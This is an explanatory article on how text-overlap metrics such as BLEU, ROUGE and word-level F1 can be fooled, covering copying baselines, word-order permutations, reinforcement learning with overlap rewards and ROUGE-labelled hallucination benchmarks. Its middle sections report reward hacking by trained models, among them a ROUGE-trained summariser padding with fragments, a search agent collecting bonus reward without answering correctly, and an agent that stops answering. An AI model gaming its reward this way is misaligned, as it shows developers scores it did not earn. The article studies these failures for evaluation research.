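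### Copying when the task is to reword

Copying scores highest when the reference is close to the input, as in paraphrasing, where a system has to restate a sentence in different words. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, returned every input sentence unchanged, which preserves the meaning perfectly but involves no rewording.

On pairs of tweets that link to the same web page, copying one tweet unchanged scored 65.3 on BLEU, while the best trained system in earlier papers scored 45.7. Mao and Lee could cut off the first 42% of each tweet and still beat the trained system. On pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, copying scored slightly lower on BLEU (41.6 against 43.5) but higher on METEOR. These comparisons are inexact because earlier papers had not said which sentences they used for testing. Mao and Lee therefore repeated the test on hundreds of random samples and found that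 copying scored about as well, or better.

Copying scored only 19.0 BLEU on a third collection, made up of captions that different people wrote for the same photograph, while the best trained system scored 44.0. Two people describing a photograph often mention different things, so one caption is a poor match for another. How well copying scores therefore depends on how the dataset's builders obtained their references.

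*Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) extends the finding to ROUGE. On the Quora questions, copying the input unchanged got the best ROUGE and BLEU scores of any method tested, and even the best iBLEU score, although iBLEU is a version of BLEU that subtracts points for copying. People also compared pairs of paraphrases, and ROUGE-1 matched their choice in only 22% of the comparisons and ROUGE-2 in 5%. On another collection, whose references had been filtered to have a different sentence structure from the input, copying came last.

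### How many word orders share one score

Each of these tricks produces one bad text per input. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) instead asked how many different texts would get the same score as a given translation.

BLEU counts which n-grams match, but it doesn't matter where in the candidate they occur. Suppose a candidate has k words, and b of its k − 1 pairs of neighbouring words match a reference. Cutting the sentence at each pair that doesn't match leaves k − b blocks. Moving these blocks around breaks none of the matching pairs. It also breaks none of the longer matches, because every matching run of three or four words is made up of matching pairs. The blocks can go in any order, so there are

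(k − b)!

arrangements that score at least as well as the original.

One example is a machine translation of an Arabic news sentence that starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". It has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching word pairs, so it splits into eight blocks, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, ways. One arrangement begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane". For some longer sentences from one of the best systems in a 2005 translation contest, the number of possible arrangements was above 10⁷³.

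Words that match none of the references can be changed even more freely. "When" and "taken" are not in any of the references for this sentence, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score.

The number of arrangements shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference, because more pairs match, which leaves fewer blocks. A perfect copy is a single block with one arrangement. The false answer from earlier, "The novel was published in 1831", has six words and four matching pairs, so it has two blocks. Swapping them gives "1831 the novel was published in", which gets the same BLEU score. The same reasoning applies to ROUGE-2. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so all 720 arrangements of the six words in "The novel was published in 1813" score 1.00.

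Callison-Burch and colleagues present this as a theoretical argument, and no translation system shuffles its output at random. But it shows that very different texts can get the same score. People are unlikely to consider all 40,320 versions equally good, so a system's translations could get better or worse while its BLEU score stayed the same.

### Would anyone be fooled?

Anyone who read Mu and Lim's fragments, or an answer that repeats the same question five times, would reject them. Mu and Lim anticipate this objection and accept that their attack is easy to detect. They chose obviously broken text so that they would not need human judges to prove it was bad. They think the result is worse for the metrics because even a crude attack worked. They expect attackers to move on to fluent sentences with false content if scorers begin to reject ungrammatical text.

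The reply is convincing about the metrics, and Krishna and colleagues' random answers support it. Those answers are ordinary paragraphs written by people, so no grammar check would catch them. Someone would have to read both the question and the answer to notice that the answer is irrelevant.

Whether nonsense answers are caught also depends on whether anyone reads them. Mu and Lim cite a survey by van der Lee and colleagues in which more than 90% of papers on neural text generation used automatic scores as their main evidence, and about half used nothing else. Public rankings compute scores without a person reading each answer. Still, researchers read samples of their own systems' output, and a team that submitted fragments would have trouble describing its method in a paper. Such deliberate fraud seems unlikely to be common, and none of these experiments found a case of it.

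### Systems built in good faith

The experiments prove that a bad text can get a high overlap score, but not that real systems got their scores in the same way. SimCLS scored nearly the same as the fragments on ROUGE-1, but its summaries were readable. Mu and Lim say their results do not affect the practical usefulness of existing summarisers, because most learned to predict the text of reference summaries and did not train on ROUGE itself.

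The experiments do weaken the inference from a difference in scores to a difference in quality. Krishna and colleagues built their system to use the Wikipedia passages it retrieved, but when they replaced those passages with random ones, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. This was not a fault in the metric, because human judges did not clearly prefer the answers based on relevant passages either. But a reader of the ranking would have assumed that the leading system was using its sources, and could not have learned from the score that it wasn't.

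Mao and Lee raise a similar doubt about paraphrasing. Earlier papers on their datasets showed only a few examples of output, so readers could not tell whether the trained systems were rewording sentences or mostly copying them.

Callison-Burch and colleagues have evidence that BLEU can also make the opposite error and rank a good, real translation too low. In the 2005 contest, the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges rated best ranked sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, so its wording differed from that of the automatic systems. With this entry included, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the seven entries preserved. Without it, BLEU explained 87%. BLEU worked well for comparing similar systems but badly for comparing different kinds. In another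 test, it greatly underrated a translation program based on hand-written rules.

Ordinary development has also produced higher scores than the translations deserved. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues describe three cases from their own translation work in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*. The cause was BLEU's brevity penalty, which compares total lengths over a whole test set. A system can therefore write too much for some sentences and too little for others without being penalized.

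In one case, researchers trained one system for news articles, another for blogs and a third for both. Each specialist had a higher BLEU score than the general system on its own kind of text. But when the two kinds of text were pooled, the general system scored one point higher than the specialists. It was equally wordy on both, which happened to put more of its words into news, the easier kind.

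In another case, Chiang and colleagues let a translation system skip whole sentences. It left out 8–10% of the text it was supposed to translate, and its BLEU score did not fall significantly. Its developers had tuned its settings to maximise BLEU, which was standard practice and not an attempt to cheat, but BLEU barely penalised dropped sentences.

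## What happens when a system is trained on the overlap score?

Mu and Lim had to design their attack on ROUGE. Training can produce similar text without anyone designing it, because developers can use an overlap score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For a language model, one round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, choosing words partly at random so that the answers differ.
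2. A scorer compares each answer with the reference, and the overlap score becomes the reward.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become likelier and the others less likely.

A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates the direction and size of the adjustment from

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

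Suppose the group consists of the two answers about the novel from 1813. On ROUGE-1 F1, the true answer scores 0.36 and the false one 0.83. The average is 0.60, so the true answer has an advantage of −1 and the false one +1, and the model becomes more likely to give the wrong date. The calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Over thousands of rounds, training strengthens any habit that tends to raise the score, even if the developers don't know that it exists. Many developers also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point, which limits the effect but doesn't change its direction.

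### A summariser trained on ROUGE

Overlap metrics were the usual rewards in early work on text generation, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) reported the best-known failure in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a news summariser to imitate reference summaries word by word, then continued its training with ROUGE-L as the reward. Another version combined the two objectives. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

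| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summariser trained with ROUGE-L as its only reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. Its ratings fell for relevance as well as readability, so the content of the summaries got worse along with the writing.

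The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing story finished "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation-only summary of the same story. The padding rule explains why these fragments can raise the score. At a score of 50, added words raise ROUGE-1 if more than 25% of them match unused words in the reference. Five of this summary's last 14 words (36%) do so ("Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "race" and "and").

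Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly, so ROUGE-2 was not a safe training target either, even though it is harder to game with scrambled text.

The mixed version scored about two points lower on ROUGE-L than the version trained on ROUGE-L alone, but it got the best human ratings. Its imitation objective penalizes unnatural word sequences, which ROUGE-L does not. Paulus and colleagues had expected such sequences and designed the mixture to prevent them. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same kind of mixture to keep its summaries readable.

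### BLEU as a substitute for a reward model

Developers usually train chat models with a reward model, a separate model trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which one people would prefer. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could do the same job with fewer resources.

The researchers began with 889 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had picked a winner. BLEU with five machine-written references matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. In one example, the matching n-grams included the correct population figure and the headings the prompt required, so some of the overlap reflected accuracy and instruction following.

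Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with existing reference answers and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest. They ran GRPO once through these prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They compared the result with GRPO using the reward model or random rewards, and with fine-tuning the model to imitate the references word by word. An LLM judge scored the models on four sets of open-ended prompts. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

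| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models. The larger Qwen model gained 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 when trained with the reward model, and the smaller one gained 3.7, compared with 6.1. Fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of steps, without any reward, did better than BLEU training on both Qwen models.

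The trained models' answers did not show the patterns seen in the ROUGE-only summariser's output. They were shorter and less repetitive than those of the Qwen models fine-tuned for one pass. The larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references begin with that word, so training on BLEU probably did not cause this.

Two of the paper's co-authors, who did not know which model had written which answer, also compared 120 answers from the BLEU-trained model with answers from the model trained on the reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second judge therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases.

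Chang and colleagues checked factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support for each one. On questions about current facts, it found support for 64% of the BLEU-trained model's claims, 56% of the reward-model version's, and 57% of the fine-tuned version's. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest VeriScore, which combines accuracy with the number of supported claims, on two of the three question sets, and it tied with the reward-model version on the third.

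That is good evidence that BLEU training need not make answers less truthful. But VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer to the question is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named a woman and wrongly said she was still alive. VeriScore rejected that claim but accepted most of the others, including that she had lived through the First World War.

### Where the same kind of reward did worse

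*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BLEU experiment with different references while testing a rival method. BLEU training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five sets of open-ended prompts from 9.6 to 23.8. Fine-tuning on the same prompts raised it to 26.7, and training with a reward model to 28.8. The three methods ranked in the same order for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a larger gap. Its Llama model, trained with a reward model, scored about 13 points higher than the Llama from *BLEUBERI*, though the two had different training recipes.

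Jiang and colleagues' method rewards a model for using keywords from the reference in the right order, and divides by the length of the longer keyword sequence. When they rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared, which is a form of recall without a length limit, the model predictably wrote extremely long answers to cover more of them, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used ROUGE-L as the reward for two Qwen models already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers 3.21 out of 5 before training with this reward and 2.62 after. The larger model fell from 3.59 to 3.37, and the share of repeated word pairs in its answers rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. Its answers also became more generic. When asked to categorize some AI technologies, it tended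 to define each one instead. Human raters, who were again the researchers themselves, however, scored the larger model slightly higher after training, at 3.31 compared with 3.21 before.

The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during this training, so the model barely learned to match the references. That may have been fortunate, because many references came from Reddit, and fine-tuning the larger model directly on them lowered its GPT-4 rating to 2.59.

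Training a translation model on BLEU can raise its BLEU score while lowering its scores on other quality metrics. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with BLEU as the reward. From Chinese to English, its BLEU score rose from 18.2 to 23.6, but it lost about three points on each of two learned quality metrics, which are models trained on human ratings of translations. From English to Chinese, all three scores rose.

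### Short answers and word-level F1

Developers also use word-level F1 to train search agents, language models that look things up before giving a short factual answer. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on F1 with training on exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. On seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on F1 reached a lower F1 (0.471) than the same model trained on exact match (0.496).

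The F1-trained model had gradually stopped answering. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable when it did answer, but an empty answer scored zero, the same as a wrong one, so the reward did not discourage empty answers. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for failing to search and 0.1 for failing to answer. The model's F1 then rose to 0.525, above that of the model trained on exact match. But exact match also gives zero for both wrong and missing answers, so this scoring alone can't explain why the F1-trained model originally did worse.

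Other teams found the opposite. *R1-Searcher* (2025) got better results from F1 than from exact match, but its exact-match reward also subtracted a point for wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched to F1 after a reward it calls exact match led the model to write very long answers in an attempt to include the right one. That tactic works only if the scorer accepts any answer containing the reference. Because the references are so short, F1 penalizes the extra words.

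Adding other goals to F1 can create new loopholes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward included extra points for citing evidence, searching efficiently and similar behaviour. The total reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent could earn the extra points without answering correctly. Verma reports that the problem stopped after the extra points were multiplied by a factor that is zero when F1 is zero and increases with F1. This is one practitioner's account, and some of its results are still unreconciled. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) found a milder case. Of the three reward designs it compared, the one that gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format produced the highest training reward and the lowest exact-match rate during training, though only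 by about one percentage point.

Verma's fix also depends on whether F1 fairly measures correctness. With full-sentence references, the false answer "The novel was published in 1831" would get a factor of 0.58, while the true answer "It came out in 1813" would get only 0.21.

Some developers now add penalties for known tricks to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI, an overlap metric for simplified text, "out of necessity rather than preference". Its reward deducts points when the output copies the source unchanged or runs more than five words longer than the reference. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) added length penalties after a model that labels emotions began listing many emotion words, which raised its chances of a match.

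### Why some runs improved and others did not

The starting model seems to matter most. *BLEUBERI* mainly used models that had not been trained as chat assistants, and before training, one of them answered a request for headlines with computer code. Such a model can raise its BLEU a lot just by answering in a sensible form. A model that already does this has less to gain except by imitating the reference's wording, which may be why the models of Li and colleagues gained so little from training on ROUGE-L. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern across prompts. Training the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts where its BLEU was already high left its score at 33.4, slightly below where it started, while training on the 1,000 hardest raised it to 45.3.

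The translation results fit this only partly. From Chinese to English, a weaker 3-billion-parameter model improved on both learned metrics, while the 7-billion-parameter model declined. From English to Chinese, the weaker model was the one that declined, on one of the two metrics.

References matter too, but a stronger model doesn't always write better ones. When Chang and colleagues trained on references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then led a public chatbot ranking, the model scored 34.6, almost no better than before training. With references by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 41.9. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the training software cut the model's answers off at 512, so the difference in length probably distorted the comparison.

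Mixed objectives help when the added part penalizes something the overlap score ignores. Paulus and colleagues' imitation objective penalized poor fluency, and Feng and colleagues got similar benefits by adding a learned quality metric to BLEU. Their 3-billion-parameter model even scored higher on BLEU when trained on the mixture than when trained on BLEU alone, in both translation directions. Adding a goal is risky when the model can meet it without getting the answer right, as Verma's agent did.

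The clearest evidence on how strongly a system can be optimized for overlap before quality falls comes from an experiment without further training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) generated up to 2,048 summaries of a text and kept the one with the highest score. People liked the summaries chosen by ROUGE less than those chosen by learned reward models, and ROUGE's choices began to get worse with far fewer candidates. *BLEUBERI* used milder optimization, with one pass through 5,000 prompts, and its 1,000-prompt run did just as well. It did not test much longer training, so its results do not rule out a later decline.

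## What happens when ROUGE decides which answers are hallucinations?

Researchers also use overlap scores to test hallucination detectors. To find out whether a detector works, they need to know which of a model's answers are wrong, and checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many let ROUGE do the checking. The usual test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a set of questions that have short reference answers.
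2. The researchers compute each answer's ROUGE-L F1. If it is above a cut-off, often 0.3, they label the answer correct. Otherwise they label it a hallucination.
3. The detector, which doesn't see the reference, gives each answer a score for how suspect it looks.
4. Treating the ROUGE labels as the truth, the researchers compute the detector's AUROC, or how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one.

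A detector can therefore do well either by spotting false answers or by predicting which answers will get low ROUGE scores.

The 0.3 cut-off goes back to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They introduced semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and gives a higher uncertainty score the more the samples spread across groups. They checked 200 ROUGE labels by hand on each of two question sets. The labels were right for 96% of answers on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC stayed at 0.828 when they replaced the ROUGE rule with exact match.

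But those answers came from OPT, a model without chat training. For TriviaQA, the prompt contained ten worked examples with very short answers, and the researchers cut any further questions the model wrote. Chat models often reply in full sentences. All three researchers also worked on *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which kept an overlap test only for short phrases. The team wrote that such a test "fails" for sentence-length answers because their overlap with a short reference is always too small. They had GPT-4 compare those answers with the references instead.

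### Three mislabelled answers

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Denis Janiak and colleagues give three examples of how ROUGE goes wrong. The formula from earlier, twice the matches divided by the combined length of answer and reference, gives these scores:

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 2/13 = 0.15 | Hallucination | Correct |
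| "Relief" | "Elevation" | 0/2 = 0 | Hallucination | Correct |
| "24 episodes" | "23 episodes" | 2/4 = 0.50 | Correct | Wrong |

The second question asked for one element that a topographic map shows, and the third for the number of episodes in a television season.

No single cut-off can correct both the first and third labels. The sentence about Austen passes only if the cut-off is below 0.15, and "23 episodes" fails only if the cut-off is at least 0.50.

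According to Janiak and colleagues, the most frequent error is the one in the first row, where ROUGE rejects a correct answer because it is long. An answer of m words that contains the whole n-word reference scores 2n ÷ (m + n), which is above 0.3 only if m is less than about 5.7 times n. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words therefore counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. With a two-word reference, the longest answer that can pass has 11 words.

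The rule's strictness therefore depends on how long the model's answers are. Valjakka and colleagues found that the ROUGE-L cut-off that agreed best with human labels was lower for Mistral-7B, which gave longer answers.

Janiak and colleagues had the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), SQuAD (without the passages that contain the answers) and TriviaQA. They labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. With a zero-shot prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. On TriviaQA the figures were 29.0% and 64.8%.

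### How wrong labels favour some detectors

Label errors do more harm because they affect some detectors more than others. To see why the effect is uneven, suppose a model gives four answers to the question about *Pride and Prejudice*, and the "detector" only counts words, treating longer answers as more suspect.

| Answer | Words | Truth | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1813" | 2 | Correct | Correct |
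| "It appeared in 1831" | 4 | Wrong | Hallucination |
| "Jane Austen published the novel Pride and Prejudice in 1831" | 10 | Wrong | Hallucination |
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" | 12 | Correct | Hallucination |

The true labels give four pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer is longer in two of them, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. ROUGE mislabels one correct answer as a hallucination. The only answer it still labels correct is shorter than all three "hallucinations", so the AUROC rises to 1.00 and the detector looks perfect.

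Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved a general version of this. Let A be a detector's AUROC on the true labels. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled hallucinations that really are hallucinations. Suppose first that, among truly correct answers and among truly wrong ones, the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. A pair with two right labels then comes out in the right order with probability A. A pair with one wrong label contains two answers of the same kind, so the order is a coin toss. A pair with two wrong labels comes out right with probability 1 − A. Adding these up, weighted by how often each occurs, gives an expression that simplifies to

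measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher. Errors of this kind add noise without favouring any detector, provided that the labels are better than chance and the sample is large enough.

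The result changes when ROUGE's errors and the detector's scores share a cause, such as answer length. ROUGE tends to mark long correct answers as hallucinations. This raises the measured performance of a detector that rates long answers as more likely to be hallucinations, and lowers it for one that rates them as less likely.

Many detectors respond to length. One common method uses the probability the model gave its whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. The method therefore rates the longer answer as less certain, even though its tokens are just as probable.

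Santilli and colleagues tested this with seven ways of labelling answers, eight detection methods, four question sets and four models. Changing only the labelling method changed the detectors' ranking. Answer length alone was a competitive detector when the labels came from overlap metrics or from metrics that compare numerical representations of the text, but it ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges.

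To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers from one of the models. The language-model judges agreed best with these human verdicts, and most of the overlap metrics agreed poorly when used as they had been in earlier papers.

### The same detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. Besides semantic entropy, they tested Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own words on average, and LN-Entropy, which measures something similar across ten sampled answers. They also tested Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal representations differ between sampled answers, and eRank and LogDet, which measure how spread out those representations are within a single answer. The table gives AUROCs for the zero-shot prompt, averaged over the three question sets.

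| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
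| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on both models, whereas semantic entropy was best on both with judge labels. The contrast was greatest for Mistral on NQ-Open, where length had an AUROC of 0.934 on ROUGE labels and 0.634 on judge labels. Random labelling errors only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain the higher score on ROUGE labels, and ROUGE's errors must depend on length.

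Eigenscore and eRank lost the most on Llama, and both also correlate strongly with answer length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80.

However, *The Illusion of Progress* overstates its case when it concludes that performance drops steeply "across all methods." For Llama, three of the six detectors had slightly or clearly higher averages on the judge's labels than on ROUGE labels. ROUGE labels mainly distort the comparison between detectors rather than inflate every detector's score.

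The eRank detector is a good example of drift because Janiak and colleagues had adapted it themselves. For Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC was an excellent 0.925 with ROUGE labels but only 0.678 with judge labels. They present this as a case of ROUGE misleading the development of a method.

They had reasoned that a low eRank might signal a hallucination, because the model's representations would have collapsed into fewer dimensions. But eRank rises with length, since an answer with few tokens cannot spread over many dimensions, and ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations. eRank's high AUROC therefore probably came from the opposite pattern, with high values marking the "hallucinations". A team with only ROUGE labels could have published the detector with a wrong explanation of why it worked.

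### Repeating the answers

In their repetition test, Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in the answers to check whether length without content could change a detector's results. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral's answers before and after the duplication.

| Question set | Original | Duplicated once | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
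| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

These results are AUROCs for a detector, although the paper's caption for them says that repetition can manipulate "ROUGE scores". Repetition normally lowers the answers' own ROUGE scores.

The paper doesn't name the detector. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match Perplexity's in the zero-shot test, but the starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, while Perplexity's was 0.516. If the detector was Perplexity, its AUROC on labels that penalize length is also hard to explain. The paper reports a negative correlation between Perplexity and length for Mistral (−0.42), so longer answers should have looked less suspect and the AUROC should have been low.

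The paper doesn't explain step by step why the AUROC rises either, but the arithmetic suggests that repeating a correct answer can get it labeled a hallucination. Take the correct answer "Published in 1813" and the reference "1813". The answer has three words and one match, so it scores 2/4, or 0.50, and passes. Repeating the answer doubles it to six words, but still only one match counts, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labeled a hallucination.

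Each additional copy of an answer makes the rule stricter. A single copy of an answer that contains the reference can be up to 5.7 times as long as the reference and still pass. The limit on the original answer's length falls to 2.8 times the reference with two copies in total, 1.9 times with three, and 1.1 times with five. With five copies, almost the only answers that pass are those that contain only the reference, such as "1813", which scores 0.33 when repeated five times.

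The labels would therefore separate the very shortest answers from all the others, and a detector that responds to length could easily do the same. This is an inference. Janiak and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, or the AUROC of the repeated answers on judge labels. A judge should give an answer the same verdict when its text is repeated, so comparing the AUROCs on the two sets of labels would have shown how much of the rise came from the ROUGE labels and how much from the detector's response to repeated text.

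### Checking the main figures

The best-known number in *The Illusion of Progress*, repeated in its abstract, is a performance drop of "up to 45.9%". It refers to Perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with judge labels. The 45.9% is the difference, 0.268, divided by the lower score. A drop is normally measured from the starting value, which gives 31% here. Another table in the paper does divide by the ROUGE score.

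Percentage changes in AUROC are misleading in any case, because chance is 0.5, not 0. Perplexity scored 0.352 above chance on ROUGE labels but only 0.084 above on judge labels. It lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance, so the finding is serious even though the headline percentage is inflated.

The evidence for trusting the judge over ROUGE comes from a human study in which three annotators, recruited among friends and acquaintances, checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Here, precision is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the method flagged.

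| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the only set of counts that fits these figures, people found 70 hallucinations among the 200 answers, and each method caught 67 of them. But ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24.

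Janiak and colleagues write that ROUGE misses many errors "despite its high precision". Their table shows the reverse, and their abstract calls the precision "extremely low". ROUGE missed three hallucinations and wrongly rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers. The sentence seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which made the same mistake twice. The mistake matters because missed hallucinations and rejected correct answers call for different remedies. In this sample, errors like "23 episodes" were rare, and ROUGE mainly failed by rejecting good answers.

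The sample was also not typical. According to an appendix, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. That cannot be true of all 200, since the counts show that the two methods agreed on at least 70, but disagreements were clearly over-represented. When two methods disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a sample like this makes both look less accurate than they are. Measured against the judge's labels on all of Mistral's zero-shot answers, ROUGE's precision was 0.63, which is still poor but much better than 0.40.

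The judge's own errors could explain some of why length did so much worse on the judge's labels, but a rough check suggests that most of the gap comes from ROUGE. If those errors were random and as frequent as in the human study, the formula above would put length's true AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open at about 0.69 instead of 0.634, which is still far below 0.934. The check is rough because the errors may not be random and the sample makes them look more frequent than they are.

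### Is length a real warning sign?

Length detected hallucinations better than chance even on the judge's labels, so its success is not only an artefact of ROUGE. When Mistral was given a few-shot prompt asking for brief answers, its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its correct ones. The best length-based measure for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.713 over the three question sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama the figures were 0.751 and 0.773. Janiak and colleagues say that length can "match or exceed" detectors such as semantic entropy, which is true on some question sets but not on average.

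Other work supports a real link between answer length and hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's answers on one dataset contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer answers make more claims, any of which can be wrong.

However, length only helps detect hallucinations when answers vary in length for a reason related to hallucination. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall. For narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short, the AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than chance. Similarly, when Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral for detailed answers, its correct and wrong answers had the same average length.

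Length came last on judge labels in the experiments by Santilli and colleagues, possibly because they had asked every model to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for answers to differ in length.

Whether length causes errors is less clear, and *The Illusion of Progress* gives two answers. In the main text, it calls length "a contributing causal factor", because Mistral's accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of brief ones. In an appendix, it argues that length is not a direct cause, and points out that models often become more accurate when they write out their reasoning.

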